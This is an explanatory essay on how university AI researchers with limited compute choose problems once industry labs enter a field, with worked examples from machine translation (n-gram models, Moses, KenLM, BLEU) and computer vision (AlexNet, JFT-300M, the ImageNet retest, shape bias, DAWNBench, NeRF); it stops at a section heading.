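# How university researchers with little computing power choose problems after industry labs enter their field

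## The gap in computing power and what it does to an academic's choices

Most research on artificial intelligence happens in universities and in the research groups of large technology companies. Since about 2005, companies have entered one field after another where university researchers were already working, starting with machine translation and moving on to computer vision, game playing, protein science, language and, in 2026, mathematics. They usually arrived with more computing power than a university group could buy. The academics then had to decide what to keep doing, what to drop and what to start.

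### Compute and the bitter lesson

Researchers call the computing power used to train or run an AI model "compute". They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, or in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour of running one GPU, the kind of processor that does most AI work.

A modern AI model is a very large formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, a program runs the model on examples and adjusts the parameters slightly to make its predictions more accurate. A language model is trained to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Training takes more arithmetic when the model is bigger or the text is longer.

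More compute also tends to produce a better model. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and tracked their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. When developers split their compute sensibly between model size and data, loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11%. The network's proportions, such as its depth and width, hardly mattered within reasonable limits. This puts small labs at a disadvantage, because a student can test different proportions with little compute but can't make up for a tenfold shortage of compute by choosing them well.

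The computer scientist Rich Sutton had already drawn a similar conclusion from the history of AI in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that general methods that can take advantage of more computation beat methods built on human knowledge, "and by a large margin". In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go some twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract, and in vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton argued that building in knowledge always helps at first but then plateaus, and that a method based on search or learning overtakes it once compute gets cheap enough.

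Sutton's essay lists a few famous cases and does not count the times when more computation helped less than expected, but its point about timing matters for academics. Sutton thought that massively more computation arrives over "a slightly longer time than a typical research project". A doctoral student who builds in human knowledge may therefore get a real, publishable gain and see it discarded a few years after graduating. Sutton was also describing a fall in prices, which eventually reaches everyone, but a company with enough money can buy the computation without waiting.

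### What a university lab has

A typical academic lab is one professor, a few doctoral students and, with luck, a postdoctoral researcher or two. In *Choose Your Weapon*, Togelius and Yannakakis (2023), professors who work on AI for games, write that such a lab has perhaps a few dozen GPUs. They recall that ten years earlier, a decent desktop computer and an internet connection were enough to compete with the best.

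Academic labs are obviously short of money for chips, but Togelius and Yannakakis point to a problem that extra money would not fix. Doctoral students have to graduate within a few years, and each needs several papers as first author, the position that normally marks the main contributor, to get a job afterwards. A project that occupies the whole lab for two years has room for only one first author. It also needs a lot of software engineering, which the field does not regard as AI research.

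OpenAI built an agent that learned to play Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials and building things from them. The agent learned from online videos, and then from practice, to craft diamond tools, which takes proficient players more than 20 minutes. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) note on the first page of *Video PreTraining (VPT)* that all nine team members worked on the project full time for over six months, and that most of the author order is random. A company can run a project like that because it pays salaries whatever the order of the names, but a professor who tried it with eight doctoral students would be risking their careers.

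Grants also affect which problems academics choose, because they pay for both students and equipment and typically last only a few years. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026), published in November by the Computing Community Consortium, a US body for computing researchers, reports that the National Science Foundation (NSF) made about 20% fewer new grants in fiscal year 2025. Its funding rate fell from 26% to 19%. Universities often treat grants as a sign of research excellence when they decide on promotions, so faculty "may reasonably pursue what is fundable rather than what they consider most important". Allen and Taufer base this mostly on their own experience and ask for data to test it, but the incentive is plausible. A professor looking for a new problem has to fit it to a student's timetable and a funder's priorities before even considering compute.

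### The size of the gap

Allen and Taufer report that companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024. Epoch AI, the research group that keeps the list of notable models, found none from academia. The training compute of notable models has been doubling roughly every five months. If that pace held through a four-year doctorate, models at the end would use more than 700 times as much compute as those at the start.

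The count for 2025 is much the same. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable models, of which 87 came from industry, one from academia and five from collaborations between the two. Epoch AI picks the models by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical significance or high citation rates, so the count shows fairly well who trains the big systems but is a poor measure of who does good research. The way the models are released should worry academics more. Developers offered 45 of the 95 through an API, which lets users pay to run a model over the internet but not see its weights (the learned values of its parameters), and they withheld the training code for 80.

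On the university side, Allen and Taufer cite a survey in which a typical academic could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing (renting machines over the internet). Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues ran the survey in April 2024 for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), recruiting 50 researchers at 35 institutions through word of mouth, Twitter and Slack. The sample is small and self-selected, and the survey is now more than two years old.

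The 85% figure is also less serious than it sounds, because academics mostly use machines that their institution owns. A server with eight A100s, Nvidia's standard data-centre GPU of the early 2020s, cost less than $200,000 to buy, compared with about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. Respondents complained more about queues and the connections between machines. Some waited two or three days for a GPU, and longer before conference deadlines. 41% had no way to run one job across several machines, which rules out larger models however many GPUs the university owns. Only 17% did any pretraining (the first stage of training, which uses a very large general dataset and the most computing power), and then only on models under a billion parameters. Most ran existing models, trained small ones or did fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model and takes less computing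 power than pretraining.

### What one project can train

Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* that the median research paper on large general-purpose models used four GPUs and the median project lasted 123 days. Four GPUs running day and night for 123 days would provide 4 × 123 × 24 = 11,808 GPU-hours.

The cost of a training run follows from a rule that Kaplan and colleagues set out. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition on the way forward through the model. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as much again. That makes six operations:

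training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

An A100 GPU can do at most 312 trillion operations a second. If it reaches 40% of that in practice, it does about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour.

| Training run | FLOP | GPU-hours | Time on four GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 270 | 3 days |
| 7 billion parameters, 140 billion tokens | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 13,000 | 4.5 months |
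| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.6 million | 46 years |
| OpenAI's Minecraft agent, first stage | – | 155,000 | 4.4 years |

The project could train the smallest model about 44 times, plenty for a controlled experiment that changes one thing at a time. It could not quite train the 7-billion-parameter model once, even if nothing went wrong. The 8-billion-parameter run would take the GPU-hours of more than 130 such projects, and 8 billion parameters is small by industry's standards. The 15 trillion tokens are not an unusually large amount either, since Stanford HAI reports that leading models now train on tens of trillions.

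OpenAI trained its Minecraft model for nine days on 720 V100 GPUs, which are older and slower than the A100. Togelius and Yannakakis put the cost at a few hundred thousand dollars for a single experiment. The finished agent cost more, because the nine days covered only the general model that imitates human players. OpenAI needed a further round of trial-and-error training before the agent could make diamond tools. The nine days also exclude the prototypes and failed attempts that precede a successful run.

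The 40% is an assumption, and the actual figure can vary widely with how well a lab writes its code. Khandelwal and colleagues timed short stretches of training on various GPUs and extrapolated to full runs. With default settings, training took about six times as long as the chips' specifications implied, so it ran at roughly 17% of their rated speed. Careful tuning made it 4.3 times faster on average. Pythia-1B, an open model that originally took 64 GPUs three days, would need 41 days on four A100s with default settings and 18 with tuned ones. Even with tuning, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia would need 170 days on the A100s and nearly five years on four RTX 3090s, the $1,300 desktop cards that many labs have. So tuning can make some otherwise impossible small experiments feasible, but not the 46-year run.

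Khandelwal and colleagues also give an example of what the field loses when universities skip pretraining altogether. CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images to text, did very well in 2021, and people credited its training objective. Controlled experiments two years later showed that the objective mattered less than people had thought.

### Shared machines

Some groups can get more computing power from public computing centres. The United States has two main schemes, both in transition. ACCESS, an NSF programme, allocates time on national machines in tiers, from small requests with quick approval to large competitive ones, and has served more than 2,000 institutions. Its current award ends in 2027. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in 2024 and, by Allen and Taufer's count, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a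 half years. Access is still unequal under both schemes. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at R1 universities, the top category of American research university, made up about 71% of users of these national resources and used about three-quarters of the computing time.

In September 2026 the NSF set up an operations centre to make NAIRR permanent. The centre has $35 million over five years, according to Bruch (2026) of the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will lead it. NSF says the centre will run a portal, train users and coordinate the organisations that provide the computing, so the money is not for a large new stock of chips. Harvard, a single rich university, is considering spending nearly as much on GPUs alone. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026) describes a plan, not yet final, to buy a cluster about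 as large as the one at Harvard's Kempner Institute, which has roughly 1,100 GPUs.

In principle, British academics can get more. UKRI, the public research funder, offers successful projects up to 10,000 GPU-hours within three months through its *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* scheme, which allocates time after a light review and partly by lottery. That is nearly the whole budget of the median project, on newer chips. The government's *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026, offered more, between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours per project. The top award is close to what the 8-billion-parameter run needs. But the entire pool was up to 8 million hours, enough for five awards of that size, and the call favoured AI for science, such as in fusion and medicine. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*, reports that 43 universities have run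 414 projects on the British machines, and that an official evaluation has already found signs that demand is straining capacity.

Elsewhere in Europe, EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) offers six-month allocations on the European Union's shared supercomputers, but warns that high demand may make parts of them unavailable. The Star's *China doubles ‘AI for science’ computing scale in two months* (2026) reports the state broadcaster's figure of 60,000 domestically made AI chips at a national centre in Zhengzhou, China, more than ten times the number in Isambard-AI. The chips are not equivalent, though, and the total gives little indication of how much computing power one university group can get.

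An allocation of this kind suits one big, well-planned experiment better than the months of false starts before it, because the hours expire.

### Choosing by what one gives up

Comparative advantage is a standard way for economists to think about a weaker party's choices. A group has a comparative advantage in the work for which it gives up less than others would, which need not be the work it does best.

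Suppose that in a year a company's team can produce either 20 large trained models or 10 careful studies of how such models behave, while a university group can produce either one model or five studies. The company is better at both. But the company gives up two models for each study it does, and the university group gives up only a fifth of a model, so the group has a comparative advantage in studies. If the group gives up its one model to do five studies, and the company trains an extra model to replace it, the company does half a study less. The total number of models stays the same, and the number of studies rises by 4.5.

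The textbook argument assumes that the two sides trade, which in research happens through publication and release. A company that doesn't release its weights can leave the university group with little to study. The numbers also change whenever the company hires more people or a tool makes one kind of work easier. And a division of labour that is efficient for the field may still be bad for a particular student if conferences and hiring committees prefer models to studies.

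In the fields that companies have entered so far, academics have responded in roughly seven ways, often several at once:

- compete, by building systems meant to beat the company's;
- copy openly, by rebuilding a closed system and releasing the code and weights;
- make it cheaper, by getting similar results from less compute or data;
- analyse, by working out how and why the company's system does what it does;
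- measure, by building the benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks) on which everyone compares systems;
- change problem, by moving to a question that the company has not taken up;
- join the company.

Competing and copying are both limited by the gap in computing power shown in the table above, and by the shortage of first-author places. Four GPUs can be enough to develop methods that need less compute or to do analysis, though analysing a model's internals requires its weights. Measurement may need hardly any GPUs, only people who know the subject and a budget for API fees. Changing problem takes little compute but can mean abandoning years of expertise. A researcher can join the company without leaving the university altogether. Jeff Clune, one of the nine people behind the Minecraft agent, is listed on the paper under both OpenAI and the University of British Columbia.

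## Machine translation after Google's arrival, 2005 to 2014

By 2005 the leading approach to machine translation was statistical. Programs learned from large collections of existing text and used few hand-written grammar rules. Franz Och had helped invent some of the key methods before joining Google in 2004. In June 2005 he gave an invited talk at a research workshop in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and presented a chart headed "More data is better data". It showed that Google's system translated better the more English text it had learned from.

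Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023), one of whom was present, describe Google's arrival in *First Tragedy, then Parse*. By their account, professors expected funders to reject their pending grant applications, doctoral students thought their dissertations had become irrelevant, and many people considered moving to industry or changing fields. The paper also describes a system trained on well over a trillion words. Och's slides for a tutorial that September, *Statistical Machine Translation* (2005), include a chart with the same heading as the one in the paper, but it stops at 18 billion words plus a model built from 219 billion words of web pages. A trillion words appears only as a hope for the future, so the 2023 account may include some of Google's later work.

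### Counting word sequences

Google had enlarged the system's language model, which estimates how likely a string of words is in English. An n-gram is a run of n words, and an n-gram language model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it, using counts from existing text. Suppose the only text available is "the house is small", "the house is old" and "the house was sold". "The house" occurs three times and "is" follows it twice, so a 3-gram model gives "is" a probability of 2/3. "House is" occurs twice and "small" follows it once, so "small" gets a probability of 1/2. Starting from "the house", the model therefore gives "the house is small" a probability of 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

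To translate the German "das Haus ist klein", the system also needs a translation model, which learns from texts that exist in both languages. This model might rate "small" and "little" as equally good matches for "klein". *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2008), a patent application from Och's team, gives the usual rule, which is to choose the English sentence e that maximises P(e) × P(f | e), where f is the foreign sentence. The language model supplies P(e) and the translation model supplies P(f | e). If the translation model rates both equally, the system chooses "the house is small" because it has the higher P(e). "House is little" never occurs in the toy text, so a plain count would give it a probability of zero. The program instead backs off to the shorter "is little", and then to "little" alone, with a penalty at each step.

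The translation model needs parallel text, meaning the same text in two languages, but the language model can learn from any English text. Och had roughly 150 million words of Arabic-English parallel text and more than 200 billion words of English from the web. Doubling the parallel text raised quality by about 2.5 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale of similarity to human translations. Doubling the news text used to train the language model added only about 0.5 points, but English news was much easier to find.

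Each further half-point required doubling the text again because most word sequences are rare. Google's web model held 45.6 billion different five-word sequences, two-thirds of which had occurred only once. More text barely changes the estimates for common sequences, so most of the gain comes from sequences too rare to have appeared before. Each doubling adds new sequences that are rarer than the last ones. If each set of new sequences makes up a similar share of ordinary writing, every doubling improves translation by about the same amount. At half a point per doubling, a five-point gain would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times as much text.

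In 2007 Google's team published a model trained on about 2 trillion tokens. Brants and Xu (2009), in *Distributed Language Models*, report nearly constant gains from each doubling of the training data, even at that size. The model had about 400 billion n-grams, so Google had to spread it over many machines and send lookups across a network in batches. Xu was one young researcher who went into industry, joining Google shortly after finishing a doctorate at Johns Hopkins University in 2005.

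### What academics built together

Even without Google's data, a translation system was hard to build. Och warned that when the output was bad, a developer could not easily tell a bug from a flaw in the model. Shared software spared each group much of this work. The ACL (2005) call for entries to a translation contest at the workshop where Och spoke offered entrants parallel text with the words already matched up, as well as a working translation program. (The ACL is the main scholarly association for language technology.)

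In 2007 a group of researchers from several institutions, led by Philipp Koehn of the University of Edinburgh, released Moses, a complete open-source translation system. Moses splits a sentence into short phrases, looks up possible translations of each, tries them in different orders and scores the results. A student could now change one component and measure the effect without writing the rest of the system. A translation contest also became an annual event, known as WMT. In *20 Years of WMT*, Koehn (2025) writes that the contest's long-standing ideal is that a graduate student should be able to take part.

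Google also helped by releasing n-gram counts from a trillion words, which Franz and Brants (2006) announced in *All Our N-gram are Belong to You*. Still, Saphra and colleagues report that large commercial systems dominated the rankings for translation into English for several years. Moses and projects that pooled the resources of small labs narrowed the gap with these systems but did not close it.

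Many academics also tried to improve translation with grammar. Och had noted in 2005 that the best systems used no parser (a program that works out the structure of a sentence) and no explicit model of meaning. In Xconomy's *Inside Google's Age of Augmented Humanity* (2011), he said that translation at Google was "a computer science problem, not a linguistics problem". Koehn's history includes syntax-based models among the advances of the contest's first decade, so the research did produce gains. But Google tested promising methods at its own scale as they appeared, and its statistical system was still a phrase-based lookup table when the company retired it. Saphra and colleagues conclude that the work left no lasting inventions based on syntax or semantics, though they point out that many researchers built long careers in areas the field has since forgotten.

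### Text and measurement

Text collections stayed useful for longer. Google's new translation service initially handled only Arabic and English, and more English text could not supply parallel text for other languages. Saphra and colleagues list a corpus from the European Parliament, another from the legislature of Nunavut in northern Canada, crowdsourced translations of Arabic dialects, and a Haitian Creole collection that researchers assembled quickly after the 2010 earthquake. The neural systems that later replaced n-gram models also needed parallel text. Similar work on neglected languages has continued since ChatGPT's release.

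Academics also worked on BLEU itself. BLEU finds the fraction of single words in a machine's output that also occur in a human translation, and does the same for runs of two, three and four words. It then combines the four fractions, with a penalty BP for output that is too short:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Och's slides give three human translations of one sentence: "japan remained the biggest trading partner", "japan is still the largest trade partner" and "japan still remains the number one trade partner". Every word and word pair in the output "japan is still the biggest trading partner" appears in at least one of them, as do four of its five three-word runs and two of its four four-word runs. With no length penalty, it scores (1 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.5)^(1/4), or about 80%. Replacing "japan" with "ukraine" makes the sentence badly wrong, but it still scores 57%. "Japan remains the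 top trade partner" is a good translation but scores zero, because none of its three-word runs appears in a human translation.

These accidents partly cancel out over thousands of words, and Och cited studies in which BLEU scores for whole systems correlated well with human judgements. Even so, machine output sometimes scored higher than the estimate for human translation, though it read worse. Saphra and colleagues add that a measure based on matching phrases might favour phrase-based systems. The choice of measure mattered more because developers tuned their systems to maximise it. Och called for a "BLEU++", expecting better measures to lead directly to better translation.

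Researchers produced a series of alternative measures, and the contest used human judges. But the judges often disagreed, and their pairwise choices did not always produce a consistent ranking. In 2025 Koehn was still asking whether automatic measures were failing as translations improved. Evaluation has remained a problem through two generations of translation systems, and working on it takes far less computing power than building the systems.

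### KenLM and the 2013 contest

Better software finally let a university group use a language model of roughly Google's size. Kenneth Heafield, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, was the sole author of the 2011 paper on KenLM, a program for storing and searching n-gram models. Such a project suits a university because it has one first author and produces a result that every other group can use.

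A translation program constantly looks up n-grams, or short word sequences, so it needs the language model in memory. Heafield's *KenLM* offers two ways to store the model, and the faster is a hash table. The program converts each sequence into a 64-bit number, called a hash, which determines its slot in the table. If that slot is taken, the program uses the next free one. The table stores the hash instead of the words. Two sequences could share a hash, but Heafield calculated that this would cause only one false match in 266 billion lookups. The hash table was 2.4 times as fast as SRILM, a toolkit that academics used widely, and took 57% as much memory.

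The smaller structure is a trie, a tree in which sequences with the same ending share storage. To find "is one of", the program looks up "of", then "one" among the words recorded before "of", then "is" among the words recorded before "one of". Each entry needs to store only one word, and KenLM uses as few bits as possible for it. For a vocabulary of a million words, 20 bits are enough. Adding a 31-bit probability brings the entry for a full five-word sequence to 51 bits, compared with 144 in a hash table with 1.5 times as many slots as entries. Rounding the probability to 8 bits reduces the trie entry to 28 bits. Och had reported in 2005 that even 4 bits did not hurt translation quality. According to the KenLM documentation, the trie uses 21% as much memory as SRILM's compact version.

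Building a large model was a separate problem, because existing programs needed either a great deal of memory or a great many machines. Heafield, Pouzyrevsky and colleagues solved it in *Scalable Modified Kneser-Ney Language Model Estimation* (2013) by keeping the counts on disk and sorting them, so that the program could read through them in order with a fixed amount of memory. They built a model from 126 billion tokens in 2.8 days on one machine with 140 gigabytes of memory. Google had needed 400 machines for two days to build the same type of model from 31 billion words in 2007. (Its 2-trillion-token model used a cruder type of back-off that was cheaper to compute.)

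The team added the new model to Edinburgh's Moses system for the 2013 contest. BLEU scores rose from 27.4 to 28.2 for Czech into English, from 32.6 to 33.4 for French and from 31.8 to 32.6 for Spanish, and the system finished first in all three. Saphra and colleagues describe this as an academic group convincingly winning translation into English on modest hardware, which is a little generous. The team did not enter the contest's German or Russian tasks. The compressed model took up 643 gigabytes, so translation ran on a machine with a terabyte of memory, and the team also used time on national supercomputers. These resources were modest compared with Google's data centres but far greater than an ordinary lab's desktop machines.

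### The neural takeover

The n-gram models that had just won were about to become obsolete. They treat "house" and "home" as unrelated entries, while a neural language model represents each word as a list of numbers and can give similar words similar lists, so what it learns about one carries over to the other. Yoshua Bengio's group at the University of Montreal published such a model in 2003, and Holger Schwenk and colleagues used it in a translation system in 2006. A doctoral student who took up the idea then would have had a long wait, because it began to gain traction only almost a decade later, according to Saphra and colleagues.

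GPUs then made larger networks practical. In 2013 Nal Kalchbrenner and Phil Blunsom at Oxford revived an older design in which one network encodes the source sentence as numbers and another produces the translation from them. Google researchers published an influential version in 2014. Around the same time Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio, in Montreal, added attention, which lets the network weigh different source words as it produces each word of the translation. Neural systems swept the annual contests within about two years, Google Translate switched to them in 2016, and research on the statistical approach quickly faded.

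Koehn describes a gradual evolution from early neural language models to the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. Saphra and colleagues stress how abruptly the old approach ended. Both seem right, since the ideas developed over more than a decade but the rankings changed in two or three years. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 as a translation model and tested it on WMT's 2014 test sets.

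### Whether gaps in scale are temporary

Saphra and colleagues argue from this history that disparities in scale are often transient. The argument depends on how fast the leader is growing. If the leader's computing power doubles every a years, and what a university can afford doubles every b years, then after t years:

gap = initial gap × 2^(t/a − t/b)

The gap shrinks only if a is larger than b, meaning that the leader is growing more slowly.

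Google nearly stopped training larger language models for translation. Each further half-point of BLEU required twice the text and hardware, and well-funded groups looked for quicker gains elsewhere. Heafield and colleagues note that a recent Google language model, for voice search, used 230 billion words, far fewer than the 2 trillion tokens of 2007. By 2014 a model in the contest had used 975 billion tokens. Falling hardware prices cannot fully explain how the others caught up. Under Moore's law, the trend for computing power to double about every two years, one machine would take about 17 years to match 400 older ones. Heafield's team replaced 400 machines with one after six years, and processed four times as much text. The comparison is rough because the machines were different, but much of the improvement must have come from software.

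The condition does not hold for today's training runs. At the pace Allen and Taufer report, the compute used to train notable models grows more than 700-fold in four years. Over the same period, Moore's law would let a university buy four times as much compute for the same money, so the gap would widen nearly 200-fold. Better software helps universities less than it did in translation, because a company that is still expanding can adopt the same methods and train a larger model.

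Saphra and colleagues acknowledge that compute has been growing much faster than Moore's law, but argue that small labs can still catch up. One of their examples is BERT, a Google language model that seemed out of reach for many academic labs in 2018 and later ran on a laptop. But the largest models have kept growing since BERT, so a lab that can run it today is still very far behind them, and will remain so unless spending on the largest training runs levels off. In translation, a lab that matched Google's 2007 n-gram model had nearly matched the best one anyone had, because Google had stopped making them much bigger.

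## Computer vision after 2012

In computer vision, research on getting computers to interpret images, a university team made the breakthrough and companies followed. In machine translation, by contrast, Google entered the field with more text and machines than any university had.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the annual ImageNet contest, which academics had set up around a large collection of labelled photographs. Contestants trained their systems on 1.2 million photos in 1,000 categories, and each system then had five guesses at the category of each test photo. The Toronto team had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the next-best team. They used convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across an image and learn from examples which patterns to detect. Training one such network, now known as AlexNet,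 took less than a week on two GTX 580s, graphics cards made for video games. This was under 300 GPU-hours, though the winning entry averaged the predictions of several networks.

### Hiring and private data

Google bought the three researchers' start-up in 2013, and Hinton then divided his time between Google and Toronto. Later that year Facebook hired Yann LeCun of New York University, a pioneer of convolutional networks, to run its new AI lab. *The Future of Computing Research* (Boules, Douglas and colleagues, 2016) describes companies recruiting professors and sometimes entire research groups, with computer vision among its main examples. Twice as many new computer science PhDs were going into industry as into academia. Boules and colleagues also warned that companies held some of the most valuable data and mostly could not share it.

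Google's JFT-300M dataset contains 300 million images in 18,291 categories. An algorithm labelled the images using web signals and user feedback, and about 20% of the labels are wrong. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun et al., 2017) used the dataset to study what happens when the training set grows far beyond ImageNet. All four authors worked at Google, and two were also at Carnegie Mellon University.

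"Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era" (2017) tested networks that were pretrained on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million images, then fine-tuned to find and outline objects in photos. Each doubling of the number of images raised accuracy by about the same amount, as it had with Google's translation data. On one object-detection test, the score rose from 31.9 with 30 million images to 36.8 with 300 million, or about 1.5 points per doubling. Each network passed through its data four times, so networks with more images also trained for longer, and the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of more data from that of more training. Noisy labels did surprisingly little harm. Small networks gained less from the extra data than large ones.

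The full run took 50 GPUs two months, or about 72,000 GPU-hours. That is some 250 times as many as AlexNet used and six times what the median academic project has today. Other groups could not have repeated it even with the GPUs, because Google did not release the images. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) adds that Facebook's researchers trained on Instagram photos that anyone could view but outside researchers could not collect. By then Google had a version of JFT with nearly 3 billion images, which *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) used.

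### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

University researchers could still check whether reported accuracy figures applied to new images. For years, researchers had compared models on the same ImageNet test images, so they might have been choosing models that happened to suit those images. To find out, Recht, Roelofs and two colleagues, all at Berkeley, built a new test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019).

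"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" (2019) describes a new test set built by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as possible. The researchers took photos from Flickr, as ImageNet's creators had, and chose ones uploaded in a similar period. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw grids of 48 photos and picked those that showed a given category. At least ten workers judged each photo, and the share who picked it was its selection frequency. The researchers then chose ten photos for each of the 1,000 categories, matching the selection frequencies of the original test photos. They mostly tested models that others had already trained, so the project needed far more labelling than computing.

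Every model did worse on the new photos, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%, counting only each model's first guess. A straight line fitted the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and the models' ranking hardly changed. If years of reusing the old test had misled the field, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy on the new one, since researchers had had longer to tune them to the old test. So the progress was real, but the accuracy figures depended heavily on which photos were in the test. When Recht and colleagues used only the photos with the highest selection frequencies, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test.

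In 2020, Logan Engstrom and colleagues at MIT and Berkeley explained most of the drop. Each photo had received only about ten judgements, so some mediocre photos got high selection frequencies by luck, which made the new test harder than its makers intended. After the researchers corrected for this, about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. The new test was still useful, and companies adopted it, including OpenAI, which used it to evaluate CLIP in 2021.

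### Shape and texture

Researchers at the University of Tübingen asked what the networks used to recognise an object. The usual view was that they combined edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 1,280 images in which shape and texture suggested different objects, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then chose among 16 categories. The researchers gave the same images to four standard networks.

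People chose the shape's category over the texture's 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used network, did so only 22% of the time, and AlexNet 43%. These percentages exclude answers that matched neither category, and many of the images were hard for both people and networks.

The team then showed that the training data was largely responsible. They repainted every ImageNet photo in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which kept the shapes but made the textures useless as clues. A ResNet-50 trained on these images classified by shape 81% of the time. Another network, limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, included the right answer in its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photos but only 10% of the repainted ones. So a network could do quite well on ImageNet without learning much about shape. Training on both kinds of image and then fine-tuning on the ordinary ones slightly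 improved ImageNet accuracy and raised an object-detection score from 70.7 to 75.1.

Companies took up this measure too. In 2023 Google reported 87% shape choices for a network with 22 billion parameters, and Geirhos, by then at Google, was one of the paper's many authors. Work small enough for university labs has also continued. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026) builds on the Tübingen study. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) compares human and machine vision. Its main analyses run on ordinary processors, and it needs GPUs only to run networks on ImageNet.

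### A contest for cheap training

Stanford researchers tried to make speed and cost respectable goals by running DAWNBench, a contest open from November 2017 to April 2018. According to *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (2018), an ImageNet entry had to reach 93% accuracy with five guesses per image, and the organisers ranked entries by training time and by the cost of renting the machines. The fixed target mattered because many tricks that let a network process more images per second also make it less accurate.

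Fast.ai, a small organisation that teaches machine learning, competed against Google and Intel. One of its methods was to begin training on small images and switch to larger ones later. An image 128 pixels wide has about a third as many pixels as one 224 pixels wide, so the early passes through the data needed about a third as much computation. In August 2018, after the contest, a fast.ai team reached the target in 18 minutes on 128 rented GPUs. The run used less than 40 GPU-hours and cost about $40, and the resulting network was far more accurate than AlexNet.

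At that price a student could run many ImageNet experiments, though JFT was still out of reach. MLPerf, a larger benchmark that companies and universities developed together, soon replaced the contest. Chip makers now use MLPerf to show off very large systems, which has little to do with what one lab can afford.

### Learning one scene at a time

Another group chose a problem for which 300 million images were no help. The task was to produce a view of a scene from a new position, given some photos of it. In *NeRF* (short for "neural radiance field"), Mildenhall, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) trained a separate small network for each scene, using only photos of that scene and the camera positions. Four of the six authors were at Berkeley, one at the University of California, San Diego, and one at Google, which also donated cloud computing. Three of the Berkeley authors were credited with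 contributing equally, so one project could help several careers.

The network takes a point in space and a viewing direction, and returns a colour and a density, which is high where there is something solid. To work out one pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera into the scene and samples points along it:

pixel colour = sum of Tᵢ × αᵢ × cᵢ

Here cᵢ is the colour at point i, αᵢ is the fraction of light that the point blocks, and Tᵢ is the fraction that gets past all the points in front of it. If the first point is red and blocks 40% of the light, and the second is blue and blocks everything, the pixel is 40% red and 60% blue. The program compares the result with the same pixel in a real photo and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. After enough pixels from enough photos, the network has learned where things are without being given a 3D model.

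This simple version produced blurry images. The team got sharper detail by also giving the network sines and cosines of each coordinate at ten frequencies, each double the last. They improved the results further by sampling more points where the ray was likely to hit something. On eight detailed synthetic scenes, the method's squared error was roughly a third of the best rival's.

Training on each scene took one to two days on a single V100 GPU, and the finished network took up 5 megabytes. A competing method needed more than 15 gigabytes for the same scene, but it could prepare a scene in under ten minutes. Drawing a new view was also slow because each pixel needed 256 calls to the network, or about 164 million calls for an image 800 pixels square.

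NeRF's weaknesses gave other small groups problems to work on. Within months, *NeRF++* (Zhang, Riegler and colleagues, 2020), by a team from Cornell Tech and Intel Labs, improved the method for large outdoor scenes with distant backgrounds. Nvidia cut training to minutes or less in 2022, and Google used the technique in Maps. In 2023, after companies had been working on the problem for three years, a team from public research institutes in France and Germany introduced Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a large number of soft coloured blobs and draws it in real time. Much of the field switched to it.

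### Compressing images first

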